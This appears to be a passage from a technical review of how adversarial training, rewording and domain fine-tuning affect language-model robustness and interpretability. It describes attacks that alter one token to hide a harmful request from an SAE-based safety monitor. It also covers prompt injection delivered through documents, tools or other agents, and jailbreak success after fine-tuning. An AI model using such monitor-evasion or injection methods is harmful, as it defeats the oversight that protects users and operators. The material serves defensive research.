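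The increase in the interpretability score from 5.0 to 86.9 percent means that the new classifier changed its label much more readily when words were masked, so it was less robust to masking. It may have learned to associate strange-looking text with attacks and the labels that went with them. Because the score rises when this kind of robustness falls, these experiments support neither a trade-off between interpretability and robustness nor its opposite.

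Removal scores remain useful for comparing attribution methods on one model, since that model's reaction to masking is the same for all the methods. Comparing an ordinary model with a robust one requires at least measuring the effect of removing random words from each. If random removal also has much less effect on the robust model, part of the difference in their scores is due to a general tolerance of missing text. Correcting for this tolerance would still not detect backup evidence like the repeated warning.

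### When the explanation is less stable than the model

Explanations can also change when the model's computation hardly does. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this with SAEs in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. Researchers name many SAE features, so an SAE can describe a model's state with labels such as "medical advice" or "legal terms". If a small change to a prompt alters which labels appear but not the model's state, the labels are an unreliable guide to that state.

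The attacks targeted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on two sizes of Gemma 2 and on Llama 3 8B, and changed or added only one token of the prompt. A gradient-based search found promising tokens, tested them and kept the one that changed the SAE's activations most. The change was measured by the overlap between the sets of features active before and after the attack. If 60 features were active each time and 15 appeared in both sets, the overlap would be 25 percent.

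In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, an attack that only tried to change the readings reduced the overlap with the original prompt to roughly 20 to 30 percent. An attack that tried to make a harmful request look like an unrelated harmless prompt nearly doubled the overlap between the two. Attacks on single features switched more than 60 percent of the selected features on or off, and about 90 percent when the aim was to switch a feature off. They failed mainly on features with the lowest activity on the original prompt, many of which may never activate on any input.

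To check whether the model's own activations had changed, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each detect one concept directly from those activations. The concepts were harmful requests, business news, positive reviews and texts about art. After the attacks, the share of prompts in which a probe missed its concept rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. For harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, the rise was 0.8 points. An attacker could thus hide a harmful request from a monitor that uses SAE features, even though the model's activations still contained the information that the request was harmful.

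The probe results do not prove that everything else stayed the same. Each probe tested one broad concept, while an SAE represents thousands of finer ones, some of which should change with the text. The news headlines had only 5 to 10 tokens, so replacing one token could change a tenth to a fifth of the input. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the models' outputs stayed the same. They read a sample of the models' summaries and found that the adversarial token rarely appeared in them, but some summaries differed. The attacks targeted the SAE and not the probe, so a probe-based monitor might fail against an attacker who knew about it.

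Ordinary rewording had a smaller effect. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap in active features was 66 to 73 percent, depending on the model and the SAE. None of the individually selected features switched on or off. An SAE's overall list of features is therefore somewhat unstable even without an attacker, but its most and least active features are more stable under harmless changes.

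This instability matters for comparisons such as Elimadi's, in which the robust GPT-2 had fewer active SAE features than the ordinary one. That comparison averaged over many unaltered sentences, so a feature that switches on or off in one sentence would have little effect on the total. But a feature count doesn't show whether the same features would appear if someone reworded the sentence. Li and colleagues did not compare ordinary models with adversarially trained ones, so their experiments don't show whether robust training would make SAE readings more stable or only make the model's answers more stable.

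## Experiments with adversarial training against rewording and attack

Adversarial training has made language models much harder to attack, but it has done far less to keep their answers consistent when someone rewords a prompt. The studies measured accuracy and attack success. None of them reports among its main results whether training made the models harder to interpret, so they provide evidence only on the robustness side of the claimed trade-off. Several examine the model's internals, but only to make a defence work or to explain why it fails.

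### Attacks on embeddings and hidden activations

Adversarial training is slow when every step requires a search for the worst prompt made of real tokens. In 2024, researchers avoided this search by applying the attack to numbers inside the model. Xhonneux and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, shifted the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, as Elimadi later did with GPT-2. Casper and colleagues, in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, shifted the hidden activations between layers.

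In latent adversarial training, developers search for the shift in a model's internal activations that makes a chosen harmful response most likely. If they have no specific failure in mind, they search for the shift that makes the desired response least likely. They then hold the shift fixed and train the model to give the desired response anyway. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) lists defences against jailbreaks, poisoned training data and harmful fine-tuning among the method's uses.

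He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, compared these methods on the same models. They turned three language models into classifiers that label movie reviews as positive or negative. An attacker then appended tokens to each review, using gradients to find the ones most likely to change the label. The table gives the attack success rate and, for the largest model, the computation per training step relative to latent adversarial training.

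| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Pythia 1.4B | Computation (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% | – |
| Attacks with real tokens | 58% | 35% | 19% | 22.5 |
| Shifted embeddings | 8% | 35% | 19% | 1.1 |
| Shifted hidden activations | 2% | 10% | 14% | 1.0 |
| Cheaper method of He and colleagues | 15% | 26% | 33% | 0.84 |

The gains are large, and the trained classifiers lost little ordinary skill, since all of them still judged 94 to 100 percent of unaltered reviews correctly. Protection against shifted numbers also carried over to attacks with real tokens. By contrast, the BERT classifiers of Altinisik and colleagues gained little protection against word replacement from training on shifted embeddings. However, word replacement changes the review itself, whereas the attacks here only appended tokens to it.

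The comparison can't isolate the effect of attacking deeper layers, because the version that shifts hidden activations updated every parameter, while the one that shifts embeddings updated less than 1 percent. Training on real tokens might also have done better with more rounds, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

### Using knowledge of the internals to cut the cost

Finding the attack takes about two thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training, even without a search through real tokens. He and colleagues reduce the computation needed for both the defence and the attack, using a technique from interpretability research for the attack.

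For the defence, they freeze the model and train only a small correction to the activations h at one layer:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

R picks out a few directions in activation space, and the formula replaces the part of h along those directions with the learned values Wh + b. The correction adds at most 0.02 percent to the model's parameter count. The attack on Pythia succeeded 61 percent of the time when the correction was applied only to the last token, because later attention heads still copied the disturbance from the other attacked tokens. Applying the correction to the last 20 tokens lowered the rate to 26 percent.

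For the attack, they search for the worst shift on a smaller copy of the model and then apply it to the full one. The copy lacks a quarter of the neurons in the MLP blocks. To choose which neurons to keep, they score each neuron j by

$$s_j=\sum\left|a_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

Here a_j is the neuron's activation, the derivative measures how strongly the loss L responds to it, and the sum runs over the tokens of a small set of clean texts. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.01 scores 0.02. One with an activation of 0.5 and a derivative of 0.2 scores 0.1, so the copy would keep the less active neuron first.

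With this rule, the smaller copy cut the computation per step by about 20 percent, while the attack success rate against the finished Pythia classifier rose from 26 to 33 percent. Removing the same number of neurons at random raised the rate to 95 percent, nearly as high as with no defence. A rule based on differences in activation, without the derivative, gave 97 percent. Removing half the neurons also ruined the defence, even with the better rule.

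The score closely resembles the attribution patching that Elimadi used, so a tool for studying a model's internals helped to defend it. Using the score reduced the computation needed for training, but full latent adversarial training still protected all three models better. The experiment also provides little evidence about how readable the resulting models are. He and colleagues call the retained neurons a circuit, but they keep three quarters of the neurons, whereas Elimadi's circuits reproduced most of a behaviour with about 3 percent of the model's connections. He and colleagues also don't identify what any of the retained neurons does, or compare the size of the retained part before and after robust training, which would have been closer to a test of the trade-off.

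### Whether protection carries over to another channel

A model trained to resist an attack in one form can still fail when the same attack arrives in another. *TRACER* tests this by giving the model the same hostile text in one of four forms: a follow-up message from the user, a retrieved document, the output of a software tool or a message from another AI agent. The tasks are grade-school maths problems. An attack counts as successful if the model solved the problem before reading the hostile text and got it wrong afterwards, whether or not it gave the answer the attacker wanted.

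Six versions of a model trained only against follow-up messages failed in 18 percent of these cases. When the researchers presented the same hostile texts as retrieved documents, the rate rose to 53 percent. One explanation is that a document looks more authoritative than a casual message. The researchers don't claim to have isolated that cause, because the text's formatting and position also changed.

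In a model with 3 billion parameters, training on retrieved documents lowered the success rate of attacks through such documents from 65.5 to 6.1 percent. Attacks on the same model still succeeded 25.7 percent of the time when the text came from a tool and 26.5 percent when it came from another agent. Training on both documents and tool outputs gave the lowest average success rate across the four channels at that size, 13.9 percent. In the hospital, a model that had learned to distrust instructions in uploaded leaflets might therefore still follow the same instructions if they came from the pharmacy's database.

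The trained model was also less robust when the attacker knew about the defence. On documents, it failed in 10.0 percent of cases when the researchers paraphrased the attacks and in 23.8 percent when they wrote attacks with the defence in mind. The untrained model failed in 62.7 and 70.0 percent of cases, respectively. The training therefore did more than make the model memorise particular phrases.

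The "trace" in the method's name is the model's written reasoning. During training, the model first solves the problem without interference. It then reads the hostile text and answers again, and the training penalises it for departing from key passages of its original reasoning. At each token t of those passages, the penalty is

$$\ell_t=\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t^{0}\,\|\,p_t^{c}\big)-(1-\alpha)\ln p_t^{c}(z_t^{0})$$

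Here p⁰ and pᶜ are the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the attack through channel c, and z⁰ is the token it originally wrote. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the second probabilities have moved from the first and is zero if they are identical. The second term is the ordinary training loss on the original token, weighted by 1 − α. The penalty applies only when the original answer was right and the new text is false, so training doesn't teach the model to keep its wrong answers.

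On documents, a version rewarded only for correct answers had an attack success rate of 21.3 percent. Adding rewards for valid steps, keeping to the original reasoning and responding properly to true evidence lowered this to 13.8 percent, and adding the penalty lowered it to 6.1 percent. The last figure represents 10 failures in 164 cases, so the size of the penalty's contribution is uncertain.

None of this makes the written reasoning more faithful. The penalty acts on the probabilities of the words the model writes, and the researchers report no test of whether those words match the computation behind the answer. The training could even make attacks harder to detect by monitoring the reasoning, because the model might write much the same steps as before even when an attack changed its final answer. This is only a possibility, but it shows why stable reasoning under attack can't be used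 as a measure of interpretability.

### Latent adversarial paraphrasing

To train against rewording, Fu and Barez needed a disturbance that keeps a question's meaning, as a paraphrase does. They first gave Llama 2 13B Chat 100 questions, each in its original wording and ten paraphrases, and compared the activations at the last token, halfway through the network. The activations for the paraphrase that led to the worst answer tended to be further from those for the original than the activations for two paraphrases typically were from each other.

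This observation is weaker than it sounds, because the rank correlation between the distance and the loss of quality was only 0.36. The comparison also mixes two kinds of distance, because the originals may differ from all their paraphrases in style. A fairer baseline would have been the distance from the original to an average paraphrase.

Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop leaves the model's parameters alone and searches for a disturbance δ, which it adds to the activations after one layer. Ordinary latent adversarial training limits the length of δ and makes the loss as large as possible. Fu and Barez reverse this. They limit the change in the loss and make δ as long as possible:

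$$\max_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_\delta-J_0|\le\varepsilon$$

J₀ is the loss on a good response to the original question, and J_δ is the loss on the same response with the disturbance in place. The limit ε is meant to preserve the meaning, assuming a true paraphrase would barely change the loss.

To enforce the limit, the inner loop alternates between two steps. It first adjusts δ to lower

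$$-\|\delta\|+\lambda\big(|J_\delta-J_0|-\varepsilon\big)$$

The first term rewards a longer disturbance, and the second penalises a change in the loss beyond the limit. The loop then raises the weight λ if the loss has gone up by more than ε and lowers it otherwise. After several rounds, the outer loop freezes δ and updates the model's parameters to lower J_δ, so that the model learns to give the good response despite the disturbance. Some training examples skip both loops and go through ordinary fine-tuning.

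Fu and Barez illustrate the search with limits on the loss (ε) from 0.01 to 0.10. If the loss is an average over tokens, a rise of 0.10 nats lowers the typical probability of a correct token by only about 10 percent. A paraphrase that makes the model answer badly would usually lower it by much more, so the inner loop excludes the most harmful kind of disturbance. The training could still help if learning to tolerate large harmless shifts also protects against harmful ones nearby.

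Fu and Barez fine-tuned three models and used GPT-4o mini to compare their responses with GPT-4's response to the original question. A model's win rate is how likely GPT-4o mini was to prefer that model's response. The worst win rate is based on the lowest-scoring wording of each question.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, worst | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, worst | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 2 13B, worst | Llama 2 13B, average |
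|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 15.39 | 0.01 | 12.62 | 0.04 | 13.24 |
| Added paraphrases | 1.77 | 13.75 | 1.64 | 12.38 | 2.50 | 13.34 |
| Penalty for different answers to paraphrases | 3.09 | 11.64 | 1.00 | 10.50 | 1.36 | 12.99 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.04 | 14.98 | 1.38 | 12.06 | 2.50 | 13.81 |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 1.99 | 15.48 | 1.59 | 14.05 | 4.01 | 14.08 |

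Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method raised the worst win rate by 0.55 to 3.97 points and raised the average in all three models. However, methods that train on actual paraphrases did slightly better in the worst case on both smaller models. Even with the new method, the worst wording of a question almost never produced a response that the judge preferred to GPT-4's. The gap between the best and worst wordings grew from 45.8 to 47.8 points on Llama 3, because the best wordings improved more than the worst ones.

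The test also has too few questions to establish differences this small. The two smaller models answered 100 questions, so a gain of 0.55 points amounts to about half a question. The largest model answered only 40, so each question is worth 2.5 points. On Llama 3, the full method's worst-case score was 1.99 in the main comparison but 4.98 in a separate test of the method's components on the same benchmark. That gap is larger than the effect the method appears to have on this model.

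The training did little harm to general performance. The average over six general benchmarks rose from 59.9 to 60.4 on Llama 3 and fell from 58.7 to 58.4 on Mistral. Fu and Barez report no measure of interpretability, and the distances between activations that motivated the method measure only how far a representation moves, not whether anyone can understand it. Because the gain in robustness is so uncertain, even a loss of interpretability in these models would not be good evidence of a trade-off.

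### Cheaper ways to steady a model against rewording

Training on varied wordings might achieve as much as an adversarial search. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested this by comparing different ways of arranging the wordings during training with two methods that add a penalty. On the two small models they tried, the most reliable approach was to use many wordings but only one per training step. Compared with training on a single wording per dataset, this raised the score on the worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 on Qwen3 0.6B.

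Measurements of the training updates help explain why the arrangement matters. Different wordings of the same example produced broadly similar updates, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, but the updates had conflicting signs for 57 to 64 percent of the parameters. Combining all the wordings in one step averages these conflicting updates. The conflict was strongest in the earliest layers, which depend most on the exact wording.

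The special penalties rarely improved on this. One of them, CoIN, pulls together the activations for prompts with the same meaning and pushes apart those for prompts that only look alike. This worked very well when the prompt came with its correct answer, as it does in training. Almost all of the advantage disappeared when Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the activations at the end of the prompt alone, which is the only text available in use. The other penalty, PPCL, discourages differences in output probabilities between wordings, and its benefit did not carry over to new kinds of task.

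Training on more varied wording doesn't always help. On Llama 3.1 8B, training on one wording per dataset gave a worst-case score of 0.519, while mixing all the wordings at random gave 0.458. The measurements of updates and activations explain why some training fails, but Sadrieh and Štefánik didn't test whether a person could trace an answer more easily in one model than in another.

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of methods against small format changes, such as different separators, on 52 tasks. The methods included fine-tuning, giving the model worked examples, and combining its answers to several formats of the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues, who build on this work, report that neither fine-tuning with LoRA nor fine-tuning on varied formats made models consistently more robust. The comparison concerned robustness, so it doesn't show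 how these methods affect interpretability.

Zhou and colleagues' method, debiasing, does not retrain the model. It relies on the finding that altering a prompt often shifts a model's internal scores in one direction on average. Suppose the hospital's model answers "unsafe" when a score is above zero. A dangerous combination scores 1.0 in a tidy prompt, but untidy formatting lowers scores by 1.5 on average, so the score falls to −0.5 and the model answers "safe". Adding 1.5 to every score would correct this mistake, but it would also make some correct answers wrong. A harmless combination that scores −1.0 in a tidy prompt would rise to 0.5, and the model would answer "unsafe".

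To reduce this side effect, they let the correction depend on the input:

$$M^{*}(x)=M(x)-(w\cdot x+\beta)$$

M(x) is the original score, computed from the list of activations x. They estimate w and β from pairs of clean and altered prompts, without needing the right answers. They tested the method on three models, using classification tasks on which the models did well with clean prompts but worse with altered ones. Some alterations changed the format, while others added typing errors, invisible characters or markup. The table shows averages over tasks.

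| Model and alteration | Accuracy lost through the alteration | Share of the loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo, format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen, format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Llama, text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo, text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen, text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how often users write untidy prompts. For Qwen with format changes, the averages imply a net gain once about 15 percent of prompts are altered. For Llama with text changes, the threshold is about 54 percent, because the correction reduces performance on clean prompts more than it improves performance on altered ones. Results varied greatly between tasks, especially for Llama with format changes.

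In a preliminary test on Qwen, Zhou and colleagues adapted their method to tasks with longer answers by correcting hidden activations instead of final scores. Altering the text of maths problems lowered the model's score by 34.3 points. A correction at layer 8 recovered 69 percent of this loss, while one at layer 32 increased it by about 80 percent. Similarly, He and colleagues found that corrections in late layers protected poorly against attack, probably because the disturbance had by then spread through much of the computation.

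Of the methods here, debiasing offers the clearest reason to expect little loss of traceability. When it acts on the final scores, it adds one linear term and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so a person can calculate exactly how much it altered any score. Explaining the original score remains as hard as before. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare explanations of the model's answers with and without debiasing, so even this expectation is untested.

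## Experiments with fine-tuning on a specialist domain

Fine-tuning a language model on a specialist field usually makes it better at that field's tasks, but experiments do not show that it also makes the model both more robust and harder to trace. Training on domain texts alone has not reliably made models more consistent when users reword a prompt, and it has often made them slightly easier to attack. There is much less evidence on traceability, but the most detailed comparison of model internals found that a security model relied on fewer components than a general one.

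### Rewording within the domain

The questions in a domain dataset may all take the same form. If a hospital's training questions all begin "Is it safe to combine", the model can come to depend on that opening as well as on the drug names. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) note in *PAFT* that fine-tuning often makes models less robust to changes in the prompt. Their method draws prompts at random during training from a prepared set of different wordings. They report that the resulting models coped well with a wide range of wordings, including ones absent from the training. Sadrieh and Štefánik similarly found that training small models on many wordings improved their performance on the wording they handled worst.

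A penalty for changes in meaning can also improve robustness. The method in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* divides a model's responses to an original and an altered prompt into segments, matches the segments and penalises those whose meaning changed most. On summarisation tasks, this made fine-tuned models more robust to typing errors, deleted words, synonyms and paraphrases, and their performance on unaltered prompts was competitive. Fu and Barez also targeted rewording with their adversarial objective, but their gains were uncertain.

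In each case, the robustness comes from something the researchers added to fine-tuning, so the results don't show that training on medical or legal text by itself makes a model more robust.

Domain training can even leave a model unable to do the task. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports results for Meditron-7B, which its developers had trained on medical articles and clinical guidelines. The model had medical knowledge but followed instructions too poorly to be usable for structured clinical questions. The researchers conclude that domain knowledge and usability are independent. One model can't establish that in general, but it is a clear case in which more knowledge of a field did not produce dependable answers.

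Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate, which makes each update to the model smaller, greatly reduced the loss of general ability during domain fine-tuning, with similar performance in the domain. No method they tried removed the loss completely. A domain model that responds badly to a reworded prompt may therefore have lost some general ability because its developers chose a large learning rate, rather than as an inevitable result of specialisation.

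### Jailbreaks after domain fine-tuning

*Accidental Vulnerability* tested whether fine-tuning on harmless domain data weakens a model's resistance to attack. It compared copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fine-tuned on six datasets: electrical engineering, law, cybersecurity, general instructions and two collections of harmful requests with answers that carry them out. Each run stopped at the same training loss to make the models comparable. Three automated attacks then searched for wording that would make each model comply with a harmful request.

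The researchers also measured how far the model's hidden activations h moved between checkpoints 50 training steps apart:

$$\Delta_{\cos}(t)=1-\frac{h_t\cdot h_{t-50}}{\|h_t\|\,\|h_{t-50}\|}$$

This measure, called drift, is zero if the activations keep the same direction. The last column gives the size of the adapters, the matrices that LoRA adds. Size here means the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

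| Training data | Examples | Average attack success rate | Largest drift | Adapter size after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 18.8% | – | – |
| General instructions | 52,002 | 20.4% | 0.0026 | 18.79 |
| Engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% | 0.0002 | 18.81 |
| Law | 500 | 21.7% | 0.0002 | 18.70 |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% | 0.0002 | 18.75 |
| Harmful requests, first set | 4,948 | 42.5% | 0.0066 | 19.29 |
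| Harmful requests, second set | 4,994 | 61.7% | 0.0116 | 19.78 |

Harmful data clearly weakened the model, but domain data had little effect. Each average covers 240 tests, with 80 requests tried under each of three attacks. The percentages correspond to 45 successful attacks on the original model, 48 on the engineering model and 52 on each of the other two domain models. Chance could easily produce a difference of seven. Without any attack, the original model complied with 17.0 percent of 400 harmful requests, and the domain models complied with 17.0 to 17.75 percent. When Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 7B were tested with one of the attacks, the success rate rose by at most 1.2 points after domain training.

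These small totals combine increases in some categories with decreases in others. Under one attack, the legal model complied with five of 21 requests for copyrighted or pirated material, up from two, and with four of 17 requests for manipulative text, up from two. It complied with one fewer request related to cybercrime. The models' scores on four benchmarks of general ability hardly changed after domain training, so a broad loss of ability does not explain the results.

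Among the models trained on harmless data, the measures of internal change predict vulnerability poorly. Training on general instructions caused more than ten times as much drift as training on legal or cybersecurity texts, yet raised the attack success rate less. Adapter size rose more after training on harmful data than after training on harmless data, especially in layers 17, 24 and 31. Neither measure shows whether an answer has become harder to trace.

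### Which data went with higher attack success

The researchers then tested which properties of the datasets correlated with attack success. Attacks succeeded more often after training on data with longer responses (rank correlation 0.71), more toxic prompts (0.71) and more toxic responses (0.70). Success also rose with the variety of vocabulary in prompts (0.61), and fell with positive sentiment in prompts (−0.66) and the variety of vocabulary in responses (−0.71). The similarity between prompts and their responses barely correlated with success.

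Several of these properties can't be separated, including response length and vocabulary variety. The vocabulary score is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which tends to fall as a text gets longer. Responses in the second harmful set averaged 374 tokens, compared with about 46 in the legal set, and had a lower vocabulary score. The correlations for length (0.714) and vocabulary (−0.714) are exactly opposite, as they would be if one property ranked the datasets in the reverse order of the other.

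The published significance levels are also too optimistic. They match a calculation with 18 data points, from three attacks on each of six datasets. But each property has only six different values, and attacks on the same model are not independent tests of the data. With six points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and none of these correlations does.

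A separate mediation analysis, meant to explain how the data cause vulnerability, divided each property's estimated effect into a part that passes through drift and a part that does not. The outcome was the success of an attack on the model's embeddings at successive checkpoints. For toxic prompts, 0.82 of the estimated total effect of 0.88 passed through drift. For toxic responses, only 0.10 of 0.94 did, and the remaining 0.84 was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.59).

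These estimates are causal only if no other property of the data affects both drift and vulnerability. This assumption is hard to believe because the most toxic datasets also taught the model to carry out harmful requests, which could change its activations and weaken its refusals whatever the tone of the prompts. The researchers could have tested their explanation by making one dataset more toxic without otherwise changing its content. Without that test, the analysis only suggests a mechanism.

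### Whether the training objective matters

The same domain data can also have different effects depending on the training objective. *Objective Matters* (January 2026) compares six objectives on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using identical adapters and optimisation settings. It covers mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, with training budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over five jailbreaks and all budgets.

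| Objective | What the training rewards | Maths | Engineering | Law | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Giving the reference response | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Preferring a good response to a bad one | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Giving the response that fits a "safe" or "unsafe" label | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
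| Inoculation prompting | Giving the reference response, although some prompts openly request bad behaviour | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | Giving the reference response and preferring it to a bad one | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL-regularised fine-tuning | Learning the task while staying close to the original model's probabilities | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

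Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a model from adopting bad habits. If a prompt openly asks for a logical fallacy, for example, the model can learn to connect fallacies with such requests instead of producing them everywhere. ORPO adds a comparison between a good response y⁺ and a bad one y⁻ to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}}=L_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\ln\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\ln p(y^+\mid x)-\ln p(y^-\mid x)$$

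Here σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the weight λ was 0.05. If the model assigns both responses the same probability, Δ is 0 and the comparison adds 0.05 × 0.69 = 0.035 to the loss. If Δ rises to 2, it adds only about 0.006.

At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, robustness differed little between training objectives and more between the five models, which came from three families. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, the researchers report that vulnerability rose most steeply with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, while ORPO had the lowest attack success rate. On mathematics at 800,000 tokens, ORPO was slightly more robust than inoculation prompting, with an attack success rate of 8.7 percent compared with 9.3 percent, but much less accurate, at 60.0 percent compared with 73.5 percent.

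The averages in the table give weaker support for the distinction between objectives. On engineering, law and security, the differences are small compared with the confidence intervals of ±1.7 to 1.9 points. On mathematics, supervised fine-tuning has the second-lowest rate, although the researchers describe it as one of the more vulnerable methods. Averaging could hide a steep rise at the largest budgets, but supervised fine-tuning would then have to be more robust than most of the other methods at smaller budgets, where the researchers say the methods were similar.

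The comparison also changes the training data along with the objective. DPO and ORPO used pairs of safe and unsafe responses, which gave the models information about safety that supervised fine-tuning did not. It is unclear whether training on mathematics made the model better at it. *Accidental Vulnerability* reports 75.7 percent accuracy for the original Llama model on the same benchmark, slightly above the 73.5 percent for inoculation prompting at the largest budget, though the two teams may have tested the models differently.

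The small amount of training data may help explain why domain data had so little effect in *Accidental Vulnerability*. Its legal, cybersecurity and engineering sets contained only about 30,000 to 66,000 tokens each, close to the range in which *Objective Matters* found little difference between training objectives. Longer training could be more damaging, but neither set of experiments tests whether longer training makes the source of an answer harder to trace.

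### Fine-tuning on one task before another

Developers often fine-tune a model on a large related dataset before using the few examples they have for their own task. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) tests this extra stage on ten models that detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. One version of each model learned its task from 600 examples. The other first learned a different one of these tasks from 12,000 examples. The researchers then attacked both versions by replacing words with synonyms.

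The attack success rate rose after the extra stage in 25 of 30 combinations of model and task, while accuracy on unaltered text rose in 20. On the gender bias task, for example, BERT's accuracy on unaltered text rose from 76.8 to 77.8 percent, but the attack success rate rose from 43.6 to 55.8 percent. As a result, the share of texts that BERT still classified correctly under attack fell from 43.3 to 34.4 percent.

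The changes in the second column are relative to the rate without the extra stage and averaged over the three tasks. For example, a change of 10 percent means a rise from 40 to 44 percent. The last column counts each order of training separately.

| Model and number of parameters | Average relative change in attack success rate | Share of training sequences in which it rose |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110 million | +14.3% | 91.7% |
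| BERT Large, 340 million | +3.3% | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa, 125 million | +18.8% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa Large, 355 million | +12.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-2, 117 million | +11.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 345 million | +12.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-2 Large, 762 million | +1.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | +5.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +3.4% | 58.3% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | −1.0% | 41.7% |

Turbal and colleagues conclude that larger models suffer less from the extra stage. BERT and RoBERTa fit this pattern, but GPT-2 fits it only roughly. The training method also varied with size. The researchers used LoRA for the three models with more than a billion parameters and updated all the parameters of the smaller ones. LoRA might protect a model by leaving its original weights unchanged.

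They also trained BERT on the three tasks one after another with adversarial examples making up 10 percent of the training data. After the last task, one of the attacks succeeded less often than it did without the added examples on gender bias (26.4 percent compared with 33.1) and political bias (28.2 compared with 29.7), but more often on hate speech (25.3 compared with 21.6). Average accuracy on unaltered text at the end was about one point higher with the added examples, though they had lowered accuracy on each task just after BERT learned it.

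The experiment is strong evidence that more training on a related domain can make a classifier less robust to attack. It doesn't show whether the first stage of fine-tuning reduced robustness, because both versions had learned the target task. It also compares training on 600 examples with training on 12,600, so the amount of training differs as well as the subject. The researchers did not examine the models' internals.

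### Unfamiliar emails in phishing detection

A domain model also has to handle ordinary texts in an unfamiliar style. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studied this in models that classify emails as spam or legitimate. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a 12-billion-parameter version of Mistral with the same settings. Specialist models learned only from the Enron corpus, a collection of business emails from the early 2000s. Generalist models also learned from personal messages, newsletters, technical mailing lists and newer phishing emails.

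The table gives F1 scores. The chain-of-thought results come from generalist models that learned to name warning signs, such as urgent demands or suspicious links, before classifying an email.

| Model | Enron test, before training | Enron test, specialist | Combined test, before training | Combined test, generalist | Combined test, generalist with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.441 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.665 | 0.727 |
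| Gemma | 0.471 | 0.597 | 0.502 | 0.913 | 0.705 |
| Mistral | 0.478 | 0.809 | 0.705 | 0.838 | 0.757 |

Fine-tuning improved every model, but by very different amounts. On the combined test, varied training raised Gemma's score by 0.41 and Llama's by 0.08. The choice of model matters, but the result does not isolate the effect of architecture.

Bobe and colleagues conclude that Llama performs well on a narrow domain but cannot integrate varied data, because its score fell from 0.783 as a specialist to 0.665 as a generalist. But those scores come from different tests, so the fall could reflect differences in the emails rather than in the training. Testing both versions on the same emails would show which. Bobe and colleagues also conclude that varied data makes Gemma generalise well. Checking this would require emails from a fourth source, because the combined test uses new emails from the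 same three sources as the training data.

Training the detectors on chains of thought gave mixed F1 scores but reduced accuracy in all three models, from 68.2 to 57.2 percent in Llama, from 91.3 to 74.7 in Gemma and from 83.8 to 74.4 in Mistral. Llama's F1 score rose because its precision, the share of its classifications that were right, reached 99.9 percent. Its accuracy may have fallen because it often gave no readable label, which the scoring counted as wrong, even though the labels it did give were nearly always right. The researchers did not test whether the models' written reasons were faithful to their computation.

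### What the phishing detector responded to

To find out why their best model made mistakes, Bobe and colleagues used SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values. The method measures how much a token changes the probability of "spam" when it joins each possible combination S of the other tokens, then takes a weighted average:

$$\phi_f=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{f\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{f\})-v(S)\big]$$

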